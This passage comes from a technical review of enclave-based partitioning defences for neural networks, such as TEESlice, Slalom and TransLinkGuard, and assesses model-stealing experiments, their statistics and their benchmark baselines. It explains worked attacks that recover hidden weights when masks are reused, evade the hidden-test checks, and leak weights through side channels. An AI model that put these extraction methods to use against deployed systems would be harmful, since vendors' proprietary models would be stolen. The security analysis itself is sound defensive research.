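The most informative attacker used the victim's architecture but ignored everything on the GPU. Like the black-box attacker, this one downloaded a public model and trained it on the returned labels. The result was still 1.30 times the baseline, almost exactly the same as for the attacker who knew about the slices, so the exposed weights did not cause the excess.

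Knowing the slices' positions didn't help either. On average, the attacker who knew them did about two points worse than the one who trained the plain backbone, a public ResNet18 that a black-box attacker could also use.

For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the victim with the 16-point excess, most of the excess also appeared without the slices. A VGG16 surrogate reached 20.69% against TEESlice, about six points above the baseline. Switching to a plain ResNet18 surrogate added another five points, and including the slices added the last five.

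The ResNet18 victims show roughly how much the measurements vary. In their case, the backbone is also ResNet18, so all three columns in the next table should describe the same attack on devices that return nearly the same labels.

| Dataset | Fully shielded | TEESlice, "victim" surrogate | TEESlice, "backbone" surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.88% | 17.33% | 25.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.41% | 7.78% | 18.33% |
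| STL10 | 21.66% | 32.86% | 32.77% |
| UTKFace | 45.41% | 51.63% | 50.86% |

On CIFAR-100, the two attacks on TEESlice differ by more than ten points, which could be due to chance. On STL10 their results are similar, but both are 11 points above the attack on the fully shielded model. This gap looks more systematic, because the plain backbone scored between 32.5% and 32.8% on STL10 for all five victims. The attacks on TEESlice may have used slightly different training settings from the baseline attacks, though neither paper mentions any differences.

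Adversarial examples made on a surrogate with the backbone and slices fooled the victim 12% of the time on average, compared with 15% for the black-box surrogate and nearly 100% with no shield. A surrogate with the victim's architecture reached about 18%. Zhang and colleagues attribute its higher rate to adversarial examples transferring more easily between networks of the same design. None of these results suggests that the exposed part of TEESlice helps a thief.

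The average ratio is also a poor way to rank defences. Sun and colleagues reported a lower average, 1.03, for TensorShield, even though that defence exposes weights trained on private data.

### What happens with thousands of queries

In the main experiments, the attacker could make fewer than 500 queries on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues also tried 12 budgets from 50 to 30,000 queries, the last equal to 60% of the number of training pictures. They used the same set of surrogates to attack TEESlice and a fully shielded model, which removes the mismatch in the main comparison. For the ResNet18 backbone, they found that the attack did less than 1% better on TEESlice than on the fully shielded model (a ratio of 1.0076).

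They then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the paired accuracies. The test takes the difference within each pair, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. If the two protections did not differ, an imbalance at least as large as the observed one would occur with probability 0.81 (the p-value), so the results give no sign that either protection is weaker.

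This doesn't prove that the two are equal. A test can miss a real difference if it has too few pairs or if the measurements vary too much. With five pairs, for instance, the lowest p-value this test can produce is 0.0625, so it couldn't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even if TEESlice did worse every time. Differences can also cancel out when the test pools several surrogates and query budgets.

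To support a claim of equality, the researchers would need to choose a margin too small to matter in practice, say two percentage points, and show that the plausible range for the true difference lies within it. The papers don't report such a range. The ratio of 1.0076 is more informative than the p-value because it gives the size of the difference, but it comes without a measure of uncertainty.

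The same test gives a different answer for the 20 results in the main experiment. Applied to the differences between TEESlice and the black-box baseline, it gives a p-value of about 0.01, which would normally count as evidence of a difference. However, the attacker who used only the victim's architecture also beats the baseline with a p-value below 0.01. The test picks up a mismatch between the two sets of experiments, and that mismatch remains when the attacker ignores the exposed weights. (Both p-values are rough, because the 20 victims share datasets and aren't independent.)

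### Membership inference

Membership inference against TEESlice was right 50.00% of the time for each of the 20 victims, the same as guessing. With no shield, it was right 68.5% of the time on average.

Such uniform figures are a little odd. An attacker who guessed at random on 20,000 pictures would typically miss 50% by a few tenths of a point, and would be very unlikely to hit it exactly 20 times. A classifier that gives the same answer for every picture would score exactly 50% each time, because half of the pictures are members, and that may be what happened here. Zhang and colleagues also list the accuracy gap as zero throughout, explaining that a surrogate that never saw the victim's training data must treat members and non-members alike. The figures therefore add little to the argument that the exposed weights were never trained on private data.

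### The effect on accuracy

A partition is of little use to a vendor if it makes the model less accurate. Li and colleagues report an average relative accuracy loss of 0.34% for TEESlice, excluding AlexNet. This average combines losses for some networks with gains for others. The table shows each protected model's change in accuracy from its victim, in percentage points.

| Victim | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
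|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | +2.66 | +5.50 | +3.63 | −0.50 |
| ResNet18 | −1.82 | −3.15 | −1.29 | +1.27 |
| ResNet34 | +0.64 | −4.47 | −2.07 | +1.86 |
| VGG16 | +1.44 | +0.08 | −0.25 | +0.27 |
| VGG19 | +0.22 | +1.77 | +1.08 | −0.50 |

All the protected models have a ResNet18 backbone, which is a better network than AlexNet. Li and colleagues excluded AlexNet because this raised its accuracy by up to 5.5 points. The two VGG networks also gained an average of 0.6% in relative terms, while the two ResNets lost 1.4%. A vendor who already uses a ResNet should expect a loss closer to 1.4%.

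The losses were largest on CIFAR-100, which has the most classes. ResNet34's accuracy fell from 81.00% to 76.53%, a relative loss of 5.5%. In five of the 16 cases without AlexNet, the loss exceeded the 1% that the pruning procedure is supposed to allow. A Wilcoxon test on the 16 pairs gave a p-value of 0.75, but the gains for VGG offset the losses for ResNet, so the test can't rule out a real loss for ResNets.

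### How much faster than full shielding

The slices needed 3.44% of the network's operations on average, while the older designs needed at least 82% to stop model stealing. The share ranged from 0.27% for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 to 12.48% for AlexNet on both CIFAR datasets. Li and colleagues attribute this to deeper networks needing proportionally fewer slices. Another likely reason is that the percentages are relative to the original victim model, so the same slices would be a larger share of a small AlexNet than of a VGG19.

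Zhang and colleagues timed TEESlice on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-8700 processor, SGX and a GTX 1080 graphics card. The enclave used 32 to 64 MB of the roughly 93 MB of memory available. The table shows how many pictures each system processed per second, with ranges covering the four datasets. It includes the two networks that Li and colleagues added.

| Victim | Fully shielded | TEESlice | Speed-up | GPU, no protection |
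|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.56 | 41.3 to 85.8 | 6.3 to 13.1 | 495.3 |
| ResNet18 | 7.67 | 46.6 to 65.2 | 6.1 to 8.5 | 288.6 |
| ResNet34 | 3.74 | 40.4 to 61.2 | 10.8 to 16.4 | 101.5 |
| VGG16 | 1.55 | 42.3 to 72.8 | 27.3 to 47.0 | 103.1 |
| VGG19 | 1.27 | 52.0 to 71.2 | 40.9 to 56.1 | 83.6 |

The speed-ups here are calculated from the throughputs because one of the printed ratios is wrong. For ResNet18 on UTKFace, both papers give 6.26, but 58.03 / 7.67 is 7.57. The corrected average speed-ups are 18.5 times for the original 12 victim models and 23.4 times for all 20. Every TEESlice model exceeded 30 pictures per second, which Zhang and colleagues take as the minimum for real-time use.

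The highest speed-ups are somewhat misleading because TEESlice replaces VGG19 with a model built on ResNet18, a much faster network. A vendor willing to make that change could also run an ordinary ResNet18 entirely inside the enclave and process 7.67 pictures per second, compared with 1.27 for VGG19. TEESlice averaged 57.8 pictures per second over all 20 cases, so the partition itself gives a speed-up of about 7.5 times. An unprotected ResNet18 on the GPU was five times faster than TEESlice.

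Most of the speedup over full shielding came from moving work out of the enclave. When Li and colleagues ran the public backbone on the CPU outside the enclave instead of on the GPU, the system still averaged 44.8 pictures per second. Using the GPU increased that speed by about 29%.

The running time divides as follows:

| Part of the work | Share of the time |
|---|---|
| Slices in the enclave | 40.49% |
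| Moving data between the enclave and the GPU | 35.61% |
| Non-linear layers in the enclave | 20.96% |
| Backbone on the GPU | 2.84% |

An infinitely fast GPU would save less than 3% of the time. The split also shows why the share of operations is a poor guide to speed. For ResNet18, the slices need 4.38% of the operations on average. The rough formula used earlier for time in the enclave gives a running time 1 + 29 × 0.0438 = 2.3 times that on a GPU, but the actual figure was 4.9. The estimate is too low because the formula ignores the time spent moving data.

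Reviewers of the conference paper worried that under heavy use the enclave could run out of the one-time masks that hide its data, and that replacing them might take time the tests hadn't measured. Zhang and colleagues replied that the vendor could send new masks in batches.

### Language models and adapters

The only attack on a language model protected by TEESlice used BART, a transformer that can both read and generate text. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three GLUE tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive or negative (SST-2), recognising paraphrases (MRPC) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

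| Protection | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the enclave (black-box) | 50.92% | 68.87% | 48.38% | 56.05% |
| TEESlice | 50.92% | 68.64% | 46.93% | 55.49% |
| No shield | 92.55% | 85.05% | 66.79% | 81.46% |

TEESlice matches the black-box baseline, but neither surrogate learned much. SST-2 and RTE each have two roughly equally common answers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. In MRPC, about two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "yes" scores nearly as well as the surrogates did. The experiment shows that the attacker couldn't simply copy a working model from the GPU, but it is only weak evidence about an attacker with enough queries to train a useful surrogate.

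Li and colleagues tested the adapter version of TEESlice on four image transformers, covering two model sizes, each with two image patch sizes. They fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10. After pruning, the adapters needed 0.072% to 0.112% of the model's operations, with an average of 0.089%.

The protected models were almost as accurate as the originals. Li and colleagues report an average relative accuracy loss of 0.235%. Their table seems to list the protected model first, although its caption gives the opposite order. If the protected model does come first, the largest loss was on CIFAR-100, where the accuracy of one of the larger models fell from 92.28% to 91.50%.

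These experiments include no attack and no running times. The 0.089% counts only the adapters, not the non-linear steps or any ordinary attention that stays in the enclave. Li and colleagues don't report how many attention modules they replaced. *Game of Arrows* estimates that attention and non-linear steps make up about a third of a transformer's computation, so the enclave could have several hundred times more work than the adapters alone require.

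### Later systems and newer enclaves

Wang et al., who include Ziqi Zhang from the TEESlice group, reported in 2025 that keeping every adapter in the enclave causes excessive delays in communication with the rest of the device. A smaller adapter needs less arithmetic, but the enclave still has to receive the layer's input and return a result. Wang et al.'s system, AegisGuard, moves some adapters to the GPU, which gives up TEESlice's main advantage.

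*Amulet* also reports a latency roughly two to three times lower than TEESlice's. That would be a substantial improvement if Amulet's scrambling of the private weights is secure.

Newer hardware may reduce the benefit of either approach. On the 2023 desktop, an unprotected GPU was 27 to 76 times faster than full shielding, depending on the network. *SpliTEE* (2026), which aims to hide users' prompts from a company running a language model, found a GPU 10 to 27 times faster than Intel's newer TDX enclave for answers of up to 800 tokens. The comparison is rough because the models and machines differ. But if running everything in the enclave is less of a slowdown, a partition that spends over a third of its time moving data saves less time.

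All the security results for TEESlice described here come from the group that designed it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues repeat the claim of black-box-level protection in their review without retesting it. An independent test could settle most of the doubt about the 1.32 figure by attacking TEESlice and a fully shielded copy of the same hybrid model several times each, with identical surrogates, queries and training settings.

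## What can leak between the enclave and the GPU?

The data that passes between the enclave and the GPU can reveal the hidden weights. A one-time pad, a random mask that the enclave adds to the data and uses only once, prevents this, but preparing fresh pads takes a lot of computation. When an enclave instead built its masks from a small stored set, an attack published in February 2026 recovered the protected language model exactly, at least in simulation. Even with perfect masks, an attacker may be able to work out weights by watching how the enclave's code runs.

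### Solving for hidden weights

Suppose the enclave holds a layer with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the attacker can see what goes in and what comes out. The input (1, 2) gives 8 and the input (3, 1) gives 9, so

w₁ + 2w₂ = 8
3w₁ + w₂ = 9.

The only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3.

Recovering the weights of a layer with n inputs takes n observations of this kind, as long as no observed input vector is a linear combination of the others. The same observations are enough for every output of the layer, because each output gives its own set of equations. In a transformer, each token supplies one observation per layer, so a page or two of text could reveal the weights of a layer with 768 inputs. The attacker needs no public model and no training, and gets the weights themselves rather than an approximation.

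This is why TEESlice masks the data that passes between its private slices and the GPU.

### How a one-time pad works

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses one-time pads to let a cloud server's GPU process a customer's data without revealing it to the server's owner. It doesn't hide the weights from the GPU. TEESlice uses the same method, but it puts only public weights on the GPU, so it doesn't need to hide them.

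For a linear layer g, the method has four steps:

1. Before a request arrives, the enclave or the vendor picks a random mask r and computes g(r).
2. The enclave adds the mask to the real input x and sends x + r to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns g(x + r).
4. The enclave subtracts g(r). Because the layer is linear, g(x + r) = g(x) + g(r), so this leaves g(x).

The arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so numbers start again from 0 when they reach p, like the hours on a clock. For example, if p is 101, a layer might have the single weight 3, an input of 7 and a mask of 50. The precomputed effect of the mask is 3 × 50 = 150, or 49 modulo 101. The GPU receives 7 + 50 = 57 and returns 3 × 57 = 171, or 70 modulo 101. The enclave subtracts 49 and gets 21, the correct answer for 3 × 7.

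An attacker who sees 57 learns nothing about the input. It could be any number from 0 to 100, since exactly one mask for each number gives 57, and all masks were equally likely. But if the enclave used the same mask for an input of 10, the GPU would receive 60, and the attacker would know that the second input was 3 larger than the first.

### How large the prime must be

Zhang and colleagues state that TEESlice's version works if p is greater than 2⁸, or 256. That is enough for the inputs, which they round to 8 bits, but the outputs must also be smaller than p. In the example above, an input of 40 is below 101, but the correct output is 120. The GPU would receive 90 and return 68, and the enclave would compute 68 − 49 = 19, which is 101 too low.

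Tramèr and Boneh correctly require p to be larger than every value the network computes. They set p to 2²⁴ − 3, or about 16.8 million, and rounded the weights and inputs to keep all the values within range. Rounding lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point on the three networks they checked.

The condition in the TEESlice paper is probably an error in the text, not the software. The prototype reuses code from Slalom, and the paper also says to choose a large prime. In any case, a prime large enough for the inputs but too small for the outputs would make the model's answers wrong without exposing anything.

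### Checking the GPU's results

An attacker who controls the GPU can also return false results, for example to see how the label changes when a private layer receives altered data. Slalom and TEESlice detect this with Freivalds' check. The enclave multiplies the layer's weight matrix by a secret random vector in advance and stores the result. When the GPU returns the layer's output, the enclave multiplies that output by the secret vector and the layer's input by the stored result, then checks that the two products are equal. This takes far less computation than repeating the layer. With Slalom's settings, the chance of a false result going unnoticed in a 50-layer network is less than 1 in 22 billion.

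The enclave can use the same secret vector many times because the vector never leaves the enclave, but it can safely use each mask only once because the mask is part of the data it sends to the GPU.

### Whether the pads would run out

The worry that heavy use would exhaust TEESlice's pads comes from the paper's meta-review, a published summary of the referees' views. Several referees also worried about the security of one-time pads. The referees accepted the paper partly because earlier systems had used them and nobody had decisively shown that the pads were insecure or impractical.

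Zhang and colleagues replied that TEESlice never reuses a mask, which answers the security concern. They suggested that the vendor send a new batch of pads whenever fewer than, for example, 5% remained, but they didn't estimate how much data this would require.

The figures for Slalom suggest that masking could require a lot of storage. The masks themselves take up almost no space, because the enclave can regenerate them from a short secret seed. But the enclave also needs a precomputed value for every number the GPU returns, and ResNet50 produces 10.4 million of those numbers for one ImageNet picture. At 24 bits each, the precomputed values take up about 31 MB per picture, so a gigabyte would last for 32 pictures, or roughly one second of video. TEESlice's ResNet18 backbone and smaller pictures would need much less, but a camera that ran all day would still use a large number of precomputed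 values.

The enclave could also prepare its own pads while the device is idle, but this takes about as much arithmetic as running the public layers inside the enclave, which is the work the GPU was supposed to take over. The device could then run faster than a fully shielded one for a while, but not on average. Tramèr and Boneh recommend the method when requests come at irregular intervals but need quick answers.

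Masking also takes time, even when the pads are prepared in advance. Slalom ran VGG16 20.3 times faster than the enclave alone when it used only Freivalds' check, and 10.7 times faster when it also used pads.

### Why systems reuse masks

Language models need even more pads, because every token needs new ones. Each of LLaMA-3 8B's 32 blocks has a matrix with 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs. That matrix takes up 224 MB in the number format that masking requires, which is more than many enclaves can hold.

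*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* measured how long a model takes to start answering when each mask's effect is computed inside an SGX enclave. With a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds, compared with 3.61 seconds using a common shortcut.

As a shortcut, the enclave stores a few masks, typically ten, and the layer's output for each one. For every token, it mixes the stored masks in new random proportions to make a new mask. Because the layer is linear, mixing the stored outputs in the same proportions gives the layer's output for the new mask, so the enclave doesn't need the large matrix. This reduces memory from 224 MB to about 0.7 MB per block, and computing time from 70 milliseconds to 0.23 milliseconds.

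Each mask looks random by itself, but all of them are mixtures of the same ten masks. A list of 14,336 numbers can vary in 14,336 independent directions, but these masks vary in only ten.

### How an attacker exploits the reuse

The attack targets systems like TransLinkGuard, in which the vendor shuffles the weights before exposing them and the enclave shuffles the masked data to match. The GPU sends the enclave the data to be masked, so an attacker who controls the GPU can submit any list of numbers.

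Suppose each list has three numbers and the enclave stores only one mask. The attacker submits (0, 0, 0) and gets back the shuffled mask by itself, say (8, 4, 12). Every other mask must then be a multiple of (2, 1, 3). Next, the attacker submits (1, 0, 0) and gets back (10, 6, 15). Subtracting 5 × (2, 1, 3) leaves (0, 1, 0), and no other multiple leaves a single 1 and two zeros. So the enclave moves the first number to the second position.

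When ten masks are stored, an attacker can learn all the directions they use from about ten all-zero queries. One more query per position then reveals the complete shuffled order, so the attacker can put the weights back in order and continue with the next part of the network.

The paper timed the attack on four sizes of model, using a program that ran on a single processor thread.

| Model | Queries per block | Time per block |
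|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At that speed, all 32 blocks of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It produced 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer used the enclave.

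This attack also works on a model that the vendor trained from scratch, unlike the attacks that compare scrambled weights with a public model. Limiting the number of answers a customer can request might not stop it, because the attacker queries the enclave's masking step and doesn't need a finished answer.

The attack ran against only a simulation of the protocol, although the measurements of masking speed come from real SGX hardware. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* calls its target "TLG-like" and argues that TransLinkGuard would need the shortcut to run large models at a useful speed. The result therefore applies to any version that takes the shortcut, but not to one that computes a fresh mask each time.

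Two simple countermeasures failed. When the enclave mixed a random selection of its stored masks, the attacker needed more queries but still succeeded every time. Storing more masks lengthened the attack only in proportion to their number. Covering every direction in LLaMA-3 8B would require 14,336 masks per block, and a 128 MB enclave has room for about 56. An enclave could also check for suspicious queries, such as lists of zeros, but this would make the weakness harder to exploit without removing it.

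### Finding the hidden tests

SOTER and TSQP use a similar shortcut to check the GPU's results. They mix test inputs with the real data and compare the GPU's outputs for the tests with the correct ones. The enclave creates tests quickly by combining ten stored inputs whose correct outputs it already has.

The attacker collects two separate sets of data sent to the GPU and looks for directions that appear in both. In the simulation, only the tests had directions that appeared in both sets, so the attacker could recognise them, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else. This lets the attacker change the model's answers without detection, but it doesn't reveal any weights.

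The simulation used random numbers in place of real intermediate results. Real results from the same network probably share some patterns, which could make the tests harder to pick out.

### Pads that are used only once

Neither attack works against single-use pads. If the enclave draws each mask afresh from all possible values, a query of zeros returns random numbers unrelated to the next mask. Slalom and TEESlice are therefore safe from this attack as their designers describe them, but a vendor who mixed old pads to make more would introduce the same weakness.

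*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* suggests the same remedy as Zhang and colleagues, a trusted server that sends single-use masks in batches. It notes that the device would depend on a network connection. The batches would again be large. For LLaMA-3 8B, the precomputed values for the one matrix described above come to about 0.5 MB per token across all 32 blocks, so a gigabyte would last roughly 1,900 tokens.

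### Leaks from inside the enclave

Pads hide the data that leaves the enclave, but the enclave's activity, such as its timing and memory use, can also reveal secrets. Attacks that exploit these clues are called side-channel attacks. In 2018, Tramèr and Boneh considered most of them a minor concern for neural networks, because a network performs the same operations whatever its input is.

An enclave can leak information about the weights when it computes the non-linear functions. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered weights from an SGX enclave by observing these computations. An attacker who controls the operating system can interrupt the enclave after every instruction and see which 4 KB page of memory it is using. This is enough to count the instructions in each calculation.

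The instruction count can leak weights because SGX's standard routine for the exponential function, eˣ, takes different paths for different inputs. Above about 88.72, for example, the result is too large to store and the routine stops early. Suppose a neuron with input x and secret weight w computes the exponential of wx. The attacker increases x until the instruction count changes. If that happens at x = 20, then 20w is about 88.72, so w is about 4.44. Real neurons have several weights and a constant term, so the attacker finds several of these points and solves the resulting equations together.

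Spielman and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. They recovered all 1,200 weights and constants in its first layer of 100 neurons. With 20 search steps for each unknown, the average error was 0.008, but the worst was 4.5. With 25 steps, the worst error fell to 0.26. Even 20 steps per unknown requires 24,000 queries in total, far more than the partition benchmark allows an attacker, although somebody who owns the device may not face any limit.

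The attack has not recovered a complete network. The attacker can choose the inputs to the first layer but can reach later layers only through the earlier ones, which restrict the values that get through. In a second test network, Spielman and colleagues recovered the first layer but only partial information about the second, because they couldn't determine the signs of some values.

The risk also depends on the software. ReLU didn't leak under normal settings in any of the common machine-learning libraries tested. It did leak in one library when the compiler's optimisations were turned off, so the compiler had been preventing the leak by chance. Sigmoid leaked in PyTorch, a widely used library. It also leaked in the small version of TensorFlow that ran in the enclave, as did softmax, which transformers use in attention. Programmers can fix these leaks by writing functions that follow the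 same steps for every input, as they already do in cryptographic software.

Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues leave side channels out of their experiments. Side-channel leaks would affect a fully shielded model too, but a split model could be easier to attack through them. Its enclave receives data from the GPU at many points in the network, so an attacker could send chosen values directly to the later layers unless the enclave checked every result. None of these experiments tested a side-channel attack that used chosen values in this way.

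## How far can these measurements be trusted?

The measurements show convincingly that exposed weights help a thief, but they measure the size of that advantage much less reliably. The black-box baseline looks too low, which inflates the ratios for the older partitions and makes full shielding look safer than it probably is. For the newer defences, most errors understate the risk, because a weak attack makes any defence look stronger than it is.

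### The black-box baseline

With fewer than 500 labels on CIFAR-10, the benchmark's black-box surrogates reached between 10.9% and 24.4% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. These scores are surprisingly low for networks that started from public weights and could already recognise many kinds of object.

The individual scores suggest that something went wrong in training. The ResNet34 surrogate scored 17.2% on CIFAR-100 but only 12.1% on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 has 10 classes rather than 100 and the same query limit gave it about 50 labels per class rather than fewer than five. AlexNet, the weakest network, had the highest CIFAR-10 baseline, and VGG19 had the lowest. The UTKFace baselines of 45% to 49% are about what a surrogate would score by always guessing the largest of the four groups, which contains about 46% of the faces.

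One possible cause is the size of the training steps. Zhang and colleagues took their settings from Knockoff Nets and trained the victims with a starting learning rate of 0.1, which is high for fine-tuning. If they trained the surrogates the same way, the first steps may have erased much of what the public weights contained, and a few hundred labels could not replace it. An attacker who started from the victim's weights would be less affected, because those weights already fit the task and need only small corrections.

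An older black-box experiment used even fewer queries. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) stole a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.75% accurate. They tried ordinary supervised training, which uses only the pictures the victim has labelled, and a semi-supervised method called MixMatch, which also learns from unlabelled pictures, partly by guessing their labels.

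| Queries | Supervised training | Semi-supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.35% | 87.98% |
| 1,000 | 73.47% | 90.63% |
| 4,000 | 86.51% | 93.29% |

These attackers had two advantages over the benchmark's. The victim returned confidence scores as well as labels, and the semi-supervised attacker had all 50,000 of the victim's training pictures, without their labels. The scores probably helped little, because a network usually assigns almost all its confidence to one label for pictures it was trained on. Having the training pictures was a large advantage, but the supervised attacker didn't have it and still reached more than twice the benchmark's highest CIFAR-10 baseline. Jagielski and colleagues also don't mention a public starting model in this experiment, and starting without one should have put their attacker at a disadvantage.

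The next table shows how much the baseline matters by comparing one attack result with three baselines. The result is from the benchmark's attack on DarkneTZ for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, which scored 87.55%, compared with 95.91% when there was no shield.

| Black-box baseline | Relative accuracy | Recovered share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 19.88%, from the benchmark | 4.40 | 89% |
| 53.35%, supervised, 250 queries | 1.64 | 80% |
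| 87.98%, semi-supervised, 250 queries | 1.00 | −5% |

With the supervised baseline, the ratio falls by almost two thirds but the recovered share hardly changes, so the partition still fails. With the semi-supervised baseline, the exposed weights appear to add nothing, but that comparison is unfair because unlabelled pictures would also improve the attack on DarkneTZ. The last row is better evidence about full shielding. If a thief can reach 88% with 250 queries and a large collection of suitable pictures, hiding every weight doesn't protect this model very well.

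Semi-supervised learning may help less outside the laboratory. Liang, Li and Pang (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, attacked commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Face++ that recognise facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. Semi-supervised learning reduced the number of queries needed, but by less than expected from local experiments.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their attacker is realistic and consistent with earlier work, and they chose Knockoff Nets because respected papers had used it as a baseline. Using one standard attack throughout makes the partitions comparable with one another, but the attack may still be weak with only a few hundred queries, since they say black-box stealing usually takes tens of thousands. They regard defences against black-box attacks as a separate problem.

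Theory can't currently provide a better baseline. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that existing frameworks cannot quantify the basic limits on how much of a model an attacker can extract. The black-box baseline is therefore only the score of whichever attack the researchers tried.

A weak attack can make the newer defences look safer than they are. When a scheme's designers report that the attacker's surrogate model is no more accurate than one built under full shielding, the exposed weights may be useless to the attacker, or both surrogates may have failed to learn. TEESlice depends less on this comparison because the weights it exposes are already public.

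### The ratio and the recovered share

Relative accuracy would be a poor way to compare datasets even if the baseline were sound. The table averages the results of the benchmark's attacks on DarkneTZ over its five networks.

| Dataset | Relative accuracy, DarkneTZ | Relative accuracy, no shield | Recovered share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.80 | 6.13 | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.93 | 5.74 | 83% |
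| STL10 | 4.45 | 4.51 | 98% |
| UTKFace | 1.90 | 1.94 | 95% |

UTKFace has by far the lowest ratio, but the attack still recovered 95% of the gap there. DarkneTZ protected the models best on CIFAR-100, even though that dataset has the second-highest ratio.

An average ratio over many victim models therefore depends heavily on which datasets are used. If the benchmark had included more tasks like UTKFace, its headline figures would have been closer to 2 than to 4, even if the partitions had leaked just as much.

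The recovered share becomes unstable when the gap between the black-box and no-shield baselines is small. If these were 88% and 96%, a chance difference of two points in one surrogate's accuracy would change the share by 25 percentage points. In such cases the accuracies themselves are a better guide than either summary.

### What the attacker knows and can do

The benchmark assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture. This favours the attacker, but probably not by much, because the exposed part of a partitioned model reveals most of the architecture anyway. Liang and colleagues also found that the choice of surrogate architecture had only a limited effect on stealing models from live services.

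The assumption of a matching public model favours the attacker much more. Liang and colleagues found that pre-training mattered more than the surrogate's complexity. For a partitioned network, how much an exact match matters depends on what the enclave hides. A thief attacking DarkneTZ needs a new last layer, which even a matching public model can't provide. Attacking Serdab requires early layers whose outputs fit the victim's later ones, and a network with a different training history may not have them. When the weights are scrambled, the match can determine whether the attack works, and ArrowRevelio failed when it used the wrong GPT-2.

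Zhang and colleagues defend the use of public models as normal practice. That is reasonable for a company that fine-tunes a popular network, but the results overstate the risk for one that trains its own from scratch.

The attacker also needs suitable pictures to send as queries. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2024) found that an attack's success depended more on access to data like the victim's own than on how the queries were chosen. Similarly, Liang and colleagues found that a surrogate trained on queries from KDEF, a collection of faces with exaggerated, posed expressions, did not work well on other collections of faces.

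Ordinary photographs are easy to find, but a thief who wants a hospital's diagnostic model may have few similar scans. This shortage would make both kinds of attack harder, and probably the black-box attack most of all. In that attack the thief has to recover the whole task from the queries, while exposed weights already contain much of it. The benchmark may therefore understate how much more a partition leaks than full shielding.

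A thief who has suitable pictures may not need the victim's labels, since anyone can sort 500 photographs into cats, ships and lorries in an afternoon. In a larger experiment, Jagielski and colleagues measured how much a victim's answers add. Their victim had learned from a billion Instagram pictures, and the attacker used about 130,000 pictures, a tenth of ImageNet. The attacker's larger network included the right answer in its top five guesses 83.5% of the time when trained with ImageNet's own labels, and 84.8% when trained with the victim's answers instead. Stealing is worth more when labelling requires expertise, as with medical scans, but none of the benchmark's tasks requires it.

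The limit of 1% of the training data favours the defender. A fully shielded ResNet18 processed 7.67 pictures per second on the benchmark's desktop computer, and at that speed the device's owner could collect 4,000 labels in nine minutes and 50,000 in under two hours. A vendor could program the enclave to refuse further queries, but a camera that classifies one picture a second makes 86,400 legitimate queries a day.

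In *SoK*, a USENIX Security review that also tested published attacks and defences, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) are more doubtful that an attacker could make large numbers of queries. They argue that even 10,000 would noticeably increase a small device's power consumption, and that the defender might detect and stop them. That could protect a device's owner from an attacker, but it is little help when the owner is the attacker. Zhang and colleagues did test up to 30,000 queries, but only to compare TEESlice with full shielding.

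The query budget for STL10 is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues say the dataset has 13,000 training pictures per class, but it has about 13,000 labelled pictures in total, of which 5,000 are for training. If they used the standard split, the budget was fewer than 50 queries, which would help explain the low STL10 baselines.

### The survey of label-only apps

The attacker sees only labels, which again favours the defender. The 24 Android apps that Zhang and colleagues examined to support this assumption covered eight tasks:

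- reading printed text, handwriting, speech and identity cards
- tracking faces and detecting hands
- recognising faces and checking that a face belongs to a live person

Zhang and colleagues took the three most downloaded apps for each task from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and confirmed by hand that each returned a label without a confidence score.

The list contains at most 20 different apps, because one face-recognition app appears under three tasks and two others appear under two each. Several are also a poor match for the benchmark's classifiers. For example, a hand-tracking app presumably has to output the hand's position as continuous numbers, which may give an attacker more information than a single label chosen from ten.

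More seriously, an app can show its user something different from what its network outputs. A face-recognition app might compare a similarity score with a threshold and display only "match" or "no match". If the comparison happens outside the enclave, an attacker who controls the operating system can read the score. The survey therefore shows that many apps could keep their scores in an enclave without changing what users see, but not that they would do so.

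Coarser answers may not hinder an attacker much. In the ImageNet experiment, Jagielski and colleagues found that attackers who received only the five highest of 1,000 scores did about as well as those who received all of them. Liang and colleagues found that rounding the scores weakened attacks on live services but did not stop them. Neither result covers an attacker who sees only a single label, so it is uncertain how much that restriction would hinder one.

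The benchmark also excludes side channels, which makes every enclave in these experiments look somewhat safer than it would be in practice.

### Accuracy and fidelity

The headline results measure the accuracy of the stolen copy, which is not every attacker's goal. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants an accurate model and would be happy if it made fewer mistakes than the original. An attacker on reconnaissance is preparing another attack, such as causing the original to make errors or identifying its training data, and needs fidelity, meaning a copy that behaves like the original, mistakes included.

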